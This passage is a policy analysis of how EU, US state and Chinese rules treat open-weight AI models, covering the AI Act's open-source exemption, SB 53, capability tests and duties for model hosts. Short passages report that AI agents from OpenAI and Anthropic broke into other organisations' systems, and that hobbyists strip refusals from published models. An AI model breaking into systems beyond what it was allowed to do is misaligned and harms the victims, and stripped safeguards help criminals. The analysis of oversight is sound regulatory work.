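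Few non-profits train models that strong from scratch, and defenders of the commercial test can cite this in its favour. But a hobbyist can remove the refusals from a company's published model and keep nearly all of its abilities, using too little compute to become a provider. The version the hobbyist uploads may be more useful to criminals than the company's.

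## How the tests affect release decisions and oversight, 2025 to 2026

Developers choose their own licences, prices and registration pages, so they can partly choose whether their models qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. For example, a company with a strong model can avoid writing technical documentation by dropping a user-scale clause from its licence. How many companies do this depends on how much the exemption saves them, and the effect on safety depends on what regulators would have learned from the documentation.

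### What regulators do without

The AI Office can still ask an exempt developer how it trained and tested its model, but it has to know what to ask for. The developer then has to put the answer together afterwards, perhaps with help from people who have since left. If the developer never tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, the AI Office might find out only by asking specifically about such tests.

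The AI Office can download an exempt model within hours but has no documentation of how the developer made it. For a closed model below the systemic-risk threshold, it can request that documentation but has to ask for access to the model. The Office could make up for part of the missing documentation by testing exempt models itself, but the tests would not show which dangerous abilities the developer noticed during training.

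The loss of documentation is smaller than it sounds, because even complete documentation leaves out a lot. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers make important judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena writes about the leading labs, which have the heaviest duties under the Act. A company that ran only limited tests on an ordinary model could comply by documenting those tests.

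Companies that build on an exempt model also receive less information from its developer. If a national authority investigates recruitment software built on such a model, the software company may have little to hand over beyond the model's public description. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has had this problem under them yet.

Third, the exemption removes the requirement for providers based outside the EU to have a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation and deals with the AI Office. The developers who are hardest to reach therefore need no local contact.

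Exempt developers still have to publish a summary of their training data, but this is a weak substitute for the requirements they are exempt from. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list of what went into a dataset leaves the practices, standards and reasons behind it hidden. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers have published only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

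### How much an exempt developer saves

There appears to be no public estimate of how much the exemption saves developers. A company that trains a model with 10^24 operations already has training logs and test results, and often publishes some of them to advertise the model. Without the exemption, it would also have to put them in the form the Act requires, keep them up to date and prepare a version for other companies. A developer outside the EU would also have to pay a representative. The exemption saves nothing on the copyright policy, the training summary or tracking compute.

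The paperwork and the representative are a small expense for a company with substantial sales. Even if they cost Z.ai $1 million a year, which is probably an overestimate, that would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. A university group might have to give up a research post to pay $100,000 a year.

The incentive to drop user-scale clauses from licences is weakest for the companies that use them. Universities and non-profits would notice the saving in compliance work most, but they mostly publish under permissive licences already and have no such clause to drop. The companies with these clauses want to stop very large competitors from using their models for free, which is presumably worth more to them than a few months of a compliance team's time.

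Some companies may value the exemption more for secrecy than for the money it saves, since the documentation would give a foreign regulator details of their training methods. A company without the exemption also risks a fine for inadequate documentation, and the possible €15 million is a serious amount for a company of Z.ai's size. Both concerns are plausible, but there is no evidence that either has been the deciding factor in a release.

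Whatever its size, the saving can influence releases only of general-purpose models without systemic risk, since developers of the others cannot use the exemption.

### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of choice as a game. A "generalist" has already built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" may adapt it to a particular field. Before they start, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open-source, and what the generalist pays if its model falls short. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides whether to adopt it and how much to improve it.

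| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | Openness the generalist chooses, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions on use) |
| θ | Openness needed for the exemption |
| p | Cost of complying without the exemption, or "penalty" |
| α₀, α₁ | The model's performance before and after the specialist's work |
| δ | The generalist's share of the revenue, settled by bargaining |
| ε | The reputational benefit of openness |
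| c | The cost of running the model |

The generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The generalist pays p only if ω is less than θ. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up revenue share but gains a better reputation. It spends more on documenting and releasing the model (α₀ω) but less on hosting it, because users run their own copies. The specialist's cost of improving the model is (α₁ − α₀)²/ω, which is low for an open model and prohibitive for a nearly closed one.

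From this, Qiu and colleagues derive the penalty at which the generalist is indifferent between keeping its model closed and opening it just enough to qualify:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the specialist adds almost nothing, so α₀ and α₁ are both 1, and the revenue share is fixed at δ = 0.5, with ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.3. A closed model earns the generalist 0.49 before the penalty, and a model that just qualifies earns 0.073. The generalist therefore opens the model only if the penalty is more than 0.417. If the penalty is 0.05, it keeps the model closed and earns 0.44 after the penalty. If the model performs five times as well, the penalty needed to make the generalist open it is also five times as high.

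The main result is that the effect of a rule depends on how good the model is to begin with:

- For a weak model, the right penalty and threshold can leave both companies better off. The generalist opens a model that it would otherwise have kept closed, and the specialist improves it enough to raise the total revenue.
- For a stronger model, a sufficiently high penalty can still produce more openness, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.
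- If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist stays closed and pays. Both companies lose and nobody gets a more open model. If both are very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

Under the AI Act, p is roughly the cost of the documentation and the representative. If that cost is small compared with the revenue from a strong model, the third case applies, and the Act should have little effect on whether such models are open. This supports the argument from Z.ai's revenue but rests on the same guess about costs.

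Qiu and colleagues' model fits the Act imperfectly. They assume that a developer who opens its AI model can no longer charge directly for usage or support. That matches the broad wording of recital 103, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a developer can sell optional hosting and support and still be exempt. A real company therefore gives up less revenue by opening its model than the generalist does, so a smaller penalty might be enough to persuade it to open. They also treat openness as a single scale, which is a problem because a licence clause that affects only a handful of giant companies hardly changes how open a model is but removes the exemption completely.

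The analysis also includes only two players, although many companies publish weights because of their competitors. The paper compares its predictions with actual releases only in broad terms, for example by noting that better models tend to be more closed. Most importantly for safety, it assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, though it acknowledges that a regulator would also have to consider the risks. The results can help predict what developers will release, but not whether releasing it would make the public safer.

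### Have developers changed their releases?

Developers could respond to the commercial tests in at least five ways. The evidence that any of them has done so is thin.

**Free weights with paid hosting.** The guidelines permit developers to release free weights and charge for hosting, but they cannot have caused this practice, because DeepSeek was already doing it with R1 in January 2025, six months before the Commission published them. At most, the guidelines removed a reason to stop that the April 2025 draft would have given. Adding paid hosting does no extra harm to oversight, since the developer can at least see misuse on its own service.

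A developer can lose the exemption if it makes data collection compulsory, which gives it a reason to remove its registration form. This incentive is the most obviously bad for oversight, because without the form the developer lacks even an incomplete list of who has the weights. Hugging Face offers "gated" repositories, which people can enter only after accepting conditions. Counting these before and after July 2025 would be a reasonable test of whether developers are dropping user checks, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

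If a developer dropped the user-scale clause from its licence, it would gain the exemption and the AI Office would lose the documentation. Llama 4 still had its clause when the guidelines appeared, and there is no public case of a developer dropping one and giving the exemption as its reason. There may be few such clauses to drop. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) puts the share of Chinese open models with permissive licences at 97%, but gives no source for the figure.

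**Excluding EU users.** Meta's terms for Llama 4's multimodal models exclude Europeans, which is the clearest case of a developer treating Europe differently. The terms are weak evidence about the commercial tests, because Meta set them before the guidelines existed and Cerqueira Da Costa attributes the exclusion to data protection law. He also points out that Europeans can easily get the models from other sites. A developer that excluded the EU completely might avoid being a provider, which would leave the AI Office with nobody to question about a model that Europeans were using anyway.

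Moving a project to a foundation can matter under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a non-profit that spends its earnings on its mission is at most a steward. The AI Act's exemption instead depends on the terms of the release, so it applies equally whether a company or a charity publishes the model. A foundation could avoid the AI Act's remaining duties only by arguing that its releases are not commercial at all. No developer is known to have moved an AI model to a foundation to reduce its legal duties. If one did, regulators would have a stable organisation to contact, though the people who trained and tested the model might still work for the company.

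One developer, Stability AI, has publicly linked a withdrawal to the AI Act. It said it retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly to tidy up its range of models and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act in 2026. The decision probably had nothing to do with the open-source exemption. The rules that began to apply to image generators in 2026 require them to mark their output as AI-generated, and open-source systems are not exempt from these rules.

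### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

The quotation about Stable Diffusion comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), the largest study so far of how people who share models have reacted to the Act. Its data cover every public repository created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect. They include about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where uploaders describe their models, datasets and demonstration apps.

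A search of model cards for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and number found 2,000 matches. Two researchers labelled each match independently, then settled their disagreements. They discarded 606 cards, many of which matched only because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,394 cards that mention the Act, about one in 3,000.

Of these, 1,129 cards contained statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph long. Some uploaders declared that their model complied, and others told users that they were responsible for compliance. Few explained how they had complied. In another 137 cards, the Act was source material, for example for training a model to answer legal questions. Only nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of those uploaders treated 10^23 training operations as a threshold in the Act, but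 it is only an indicative figure in the Commission's guidelines.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues believe that some uploaders stay silent because they rely on the open-source exemption. They add that the exemption may often not cover these uploaders, because it requires a suitable licence and published information about the model, and uploaders frequently provide neither. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

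The suspicion is reasonable, but their data can't confirm it. Developers don't have to announce that they are using the exemption, so silence is expected from an exempt developer. It is also expected from a developer that ignores the law, one that publishes its copyright policy on its own website, or a hobbyist with no duties. Hobbyists are probably the great majority. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, and most are small or lightly modified versions of someone else's, whose uploaders are not providers of general-purpose models. A low rate of mentions across all of them is therefore very weak evidence about the few hundred developers, at most, for whom the exemption matters.

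The study also leaves out gated repositories, where a developer would put the user checks that might disqualify it from the exemption. It suggests that some developers may use gating to comply with the Act, rather than drop checks to qualify for the exemption. Because its data come from a single snapshot, the study cannot show whether licences or access conditions changed after the guidelines came out.

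The study shows that a regulator could not learn much about compliance by reading the site. Reports from other users add little. The study found 15 discussions in which someone reported an alleged violation of the Act. One person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen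 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For an open-weight model, such measures could at most stop official downloads and hosted access in the EU.

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has since faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

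The first formal requests, of two kinds, went out in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring make little sense for a model with public weights, because anyone can download it and its developer cannot monitor the downloaded copies.

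The other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. These requests are the most likely to have reached exempt developers.

The Commission has followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed in response.

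Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the research model involved in its attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to put on the market. So the first public argument over what counts as putting a model on the market is about an unreleased closed model, rather than an open one that a developer gave away.

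### Have any requests gone to open-weight providers?

The Commission has probably sent requests to some developers that publish weights, but it has not published the list of recipients. The copyright requests went to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models, and it would be hard to find that many without including some that publish weights. Virkkunen declined to name the recipients. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, whether the Commission had contacted them, and neither replied immediately. Huxiu's commentary says the recipients come from several regions but names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some may well be Chinese, but no public report appears to name a Chinese recipient.

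No report describes a developer having to prove that it qualifies for the exemption. The known requests concern copyright, which exempt developers must still deal with, and systemic risk, which the exemption never covers, so none involve the duties that the exemption removes.

Some conditions would be much easier for the AI Office to check than others. Anyone can read a licence, try to download the weights and see whether the site demands payment or personal data. Training compute is difficult to check because outsiders can only estimate it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute and evaluation results.

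Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU cannot enforce its decisions against foreign developers such as DeepSeek, which have no assets there to seize and give their models away. He compares them with the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has ignored about €100 million in fines from European data protection authorities. In his view, the EU can pressure companies that need its market, but a company that publishes free weights does not need it.

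He overstates this for companies that also sell services. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on Chinese models in Europe, reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. The Commission could therefore threaten Alibaba's paid services in Europe even if it could do nothing about the weights. His argument is much stronger for a developer that earns nothing in the EU, though the authorities can at least turn to any European company that builds the developer's model into a product.

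## Rules that rely on something other than commercial activity

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, does not depend on whether a developer supplies its model commercially. Its text, reproduced online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights for free meets that definition. The imaginary non-profit with a model above 10^25 operations could try to escape the EU's AI Act by arguing that its release was not commercial, but that argument would not help it in California, where its duties would depend on its size and how much compute it had used.

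### Compute and company size

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only when both conditions are met. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains this as a way to spare smaller companies and less capable systems.

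A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must follow the framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to publish only seven basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and contact details, and none of them concerns safety tests. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

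New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute, but lawmakers replaced this with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois adopted the same revenue threshold in July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The Illinois law also requires outside evaluations, which California and New York considered and dropped.

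A small or non-profit developer of a strong model therefore has no duties under the Californian or New York law if it trained the model with less than 10^26 operations, and only has to provide the basic report if it used more. Z.ai, for example, counts as small because its revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of the threshold, although its GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking in October 2026. Even if Z.ai's revenue kept doubling every year, it would not count as large until 2029.

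Californian lawmakers knew about this gap. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy if such developers became dangerous, but lawmakers dropped the clause, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous.

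The law relies mainly on an annual review to keep its definitions current. California's Department of Technology must first recommend whether to change them by 1 January 2027. It must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can check who is covered. The department can only recommend changes, so any new threshold would need another law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating companies instead of models. They note that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding although it was almost certainly below the usual compute thresholds. Regulators also have to decide which compute counts, and developers can arrange their work to stay just under a threshold. A company's total spending changes less from one model to the next than compute does. Much of the risk also comes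 from how the company behaves, such as how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff.

That last argument is strong for closed models but weak for open ones, because the company's conduct no longer limits misuse once the weights are public. Regulating the company still helps before release, when the company decides what to test and whether to publish the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested spending on research or compute as the trigger. A non-profit laboratory might spend $300 million a year in grants on AI without selling anything, so a revenue test could miss it while a spending test would not. AB 1, a Californian bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would adopt a spending test. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a developer would count as large if it spent more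 than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and evaluators chosen by the state would work inside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly supports the bill, reports that it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25.

According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, instead of using a compute threshold. The foundation prefers California's narrower law and worries that companies will face a different definition in every state.

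To apply these tests to the five releases, we assume that a rented chip performs 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Training with 10^24 operations would then cost about $2 million.

| Release | Current laws in California and New York | AB 1 in California | Michigan's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's retrained recipe model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| University model, about $2 million | No duties | No duties | No duties |
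| Company's strong model under either licence, about $12 million | No duties | No duties | Covered if the company spent $100 million in the past year |
| Non-profit's model, about $40 million | No duties | Apparently a risk assessment before release; also state evaluators if it spends over $100 million a year | Covered if the non-profit spent $100 million in the past year |

The company's strong model is the riskiest of the five, and only Michigan's bill, which is far from becoming law, would cover it. CSIS expects that Michigan's lawmakers may have to give up covering cheaper models, as New York's did. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, probably because of DeepSeek's R1. CSIS also criticised that wording, because it would not have covered a small, powerful model made by another technique.

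### Whether the technology is already public

China's draft export controls on AI technology, published in October 2026, apply lighter rules to open technology whether or not its release was commercial. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

There is a good argument for exempting published technology from export controls. The controls are meant to stop technology from leaving the country, and they can't do that once anyone abroad can download it. Publication is also easy to check. The exemption makes it safe for developers to keep working with foreign contributors on a model that is already online.

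For safety, though, this test is backwards, because it lifts controls on models that nobody can recall and keeps them on models whose developers can still withdraw them. If publishing were free of controls, a company that expected trouble getting a licence to sell a model abroad could publish the weights instead. The provision on simplified licensing may prevent this, since it implies that some open-source exports need a licence. Even under a simplified procedure, an official who had to approve the first publication would see the model at the only time when a refusal could work. The safety benefit depends largely on whether the final rules treat a first upload as an export and whether the official assesses the model's abilities or only its commercial and strategic value.

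If the five developers were Chinese and their models used technology on the control list, the student would be exempt because the original model was already public. The university, the company and the non-profit might each need a simplified licence for the first upload and nothing afterwards, so the non-profit would have no advantage over the company. The company's version with a user-scale clause might have to go through the ordinary procedure if officials decided its licence was not open-source, even though the weights would be identical.

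### Tests of dangerous ability

A capability rule would apply to any model that reached a stated level of dangerous ability, whoever released it and on whatever terms. For hacking, regulators might set that level as the ability to complete a simulated network attack like "The Last Ones" without human help. A developer whose model could do that would need a full evaluation before publishing the weights, including a test of the model with its safeguards removed.

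Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI urged the US Congress in September 2026 to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, and a strict rule might burden competitors that publish weights more than it burdens OpenAI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, define frontier models by the abilities that create the risks. This definition would change with the technology, unlike a fixed compute threshold.

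The US government seems to be moving in this direction without a published rule. According to CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 only set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. But by August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers planning to publish weights can't prepare to meet criteria that haven't been disclosed.

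A capability rule follows the risk of the five releases more closely than the other tests do. The company would have to evaluate its strong model under either licence. The non-profit would have to do the same if its model reached the stated level, which would depend on how efficiently it had trained the model. The university would probably need only a short test to show that its model was well below the level, and the student could rely on the results for the original weak model. A student who retrained the company's strong model would be a harder case. Requiring a second full evaluation would make little sense if the company had already tested a version with the safeguards removed, but a student who added new hacking skills would create a model that nobody had tested.

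Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts don't agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. They think much of the value of regulation comes from finding out about risks before anyone can define them clearly. A capability rule is also circular, because a developer has to test its model to learn whether the rule requires testing.

The answer is more convincing for hacking than for other abilities. Since Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025, government institutes have compared many models on the same simulated attacks, and each attempt costs little to run. Regulators could require a short test like this only for newly trained models above some modest amount of compute, which would exempt the student. There is no comparably cheap and trusted test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its developer.

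Tests done before release can also underestimate what a model will be able to do later. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that models reliably perform better on many tasks when they have more time to think, so a model that fails a test might pass it with ten times as much thinking time. The developer of a closed model can test it again and restrict it. For open-weight models, the limit would need a safety margin from the start, because attackers can run the model for as long as they like and use better tools as they appear.

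#### The EU's code of practice

The EU already has something like a capability rule, but only for models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models to show how they comply with the AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the code's safety chapter requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and compare the result with limits they set themselves. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not release the model until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

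The code applies equally to open-weight models with systemic risk, but publishing the weights changes what some of its measures can achieve. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model, including against further training meant to defeat them. A tendency to refuse harmful requests is therefore poor evidence that publishing the weights is safe. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. A recall would not reach copies already downloaded, so safety depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

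Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to the model. According to CSIS, signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they cannot find suitable experts. That comparison could mislead if the older model was safe only because its developer monitored it on its own servers. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that worked on the code's risk measures, argued for outside evaluators because companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry replied that the requirement went beyond the Act.

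If the non-profit is a provider, it could meet its duties by following the code. The company with the strong model would have no such duties unless the Commission designated the model, because the model's 6 × 10^24 operations are below the threshold. The code's tests therefore suit open weights better than the rule that decides which models must be tested.

### Duties for the sites that host models

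EU law puts few duties on model repositories, since the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act both put the main duties on whoever publishes the software or model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can become liable for it. But a model is not illegal content merely because it is good at hacking, and the Digital Services Act bars governments from making hosts monitor everything that users upload.

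None of the laws and bills that CSIS compares imposes duties on sites that distribute model files. The closest precedent is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, which would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. Its successors put duties on developers and, in some states, on outside evaluators.

A hosting rule could require a site like Hugging Face to ask for test results before it lists a newly trained model above a certain size, and to remove a model when an authority finds it too dangerous. Regulators would have fewer parties to oversee, because there are far fewer large hosts than developers. EU law is also easier to enforce against hosts. The EU may have little power over a foreign developer that gives away its weights, but Hugging Face has an office in Paris and sells services to European companies.

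This approach could also catch uploads that all the other tests miss, such as a hobbyist's copy of the company's strong model with its refusals removed. A host can often tell from the structure of the weights which model a file comes from, and it could apply the original's conditions to the copy. Of the five releases, the company's and the non-profit's would need test results before the host listed them, whatever their licences. The student's recipe model would pass automatically because it is based on a weak model.

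The main difficulty is scale, because Hugging Face can't examine each of its millions of models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found few user reports on the site, which suggests that reports would not make up for this. A cautious host might delete anything that looked risky, including models that defenders and researchers need. Developers could also move to a repository in another country or share files directly between users.

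A host could avoid most of this work by concentrating on the newly trained models that matter, of which there are at most a few hundred, and on files derived from them. It would not have to judge safety itself if a public institute ran the tests. The availability of models on other sites is a more serious problem. A rule for hosts would make dangerous models harder to find, which would help against careless or unskilled people but much less against a determined group that needs only one copy.

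### Stewards for free models

The Cyber Resilience Act's light duties for software stewards suggest a similar role for organisations that maintain free models. A university or foundation might have to publish a safety policy and its test results, keep a contact point for reports, tell authorities about serious incidents and help them when asked. SB 53 already requires smaller frontier developers to provide a way to contact them, report incidents and make honest statements about risk, but exempts them from the full framework.

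A light duty gives regulators a contact without deterring people who publish models for free. It would suit a public project like Apertus, whose developers already publish far more about their model than the AI Act's open-source exemption requires.

However, the software rules would fit AI models badly if copied directly. They depend on sustained support, so a university that kept answering questions about its model would have duties, while a company that moved on to its next model would not. If light duties replaced the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, the non-profit with a model trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations would have less to do than the Act now requires, at least if its release counts as commercial.

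These problems would shrink if the duties began with the first publication instead of with continuing support. An organisation that trained a model from scratch using more than a set amount of compute would have to publish its test results when it released the weights, and keep a contact point for a fixed period. These duties would apply to the university, the company and the non-profit, with or without paid support or a user-scale clause, but not to the student, who is an individual. The stronger models would still need additional, stricter rules.

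Publishing test results would take the university little extra work if it had already run the tests, and would supply much of what the open-source exemption leaves out. It is less certain that organisations would comply, because software stewards face no fines. A university or foundation that depends on public trust has a reason to keep its promises anyway. A company that publishes weights to attract customers may care less, so the same duty would probably need a penalty in its case.
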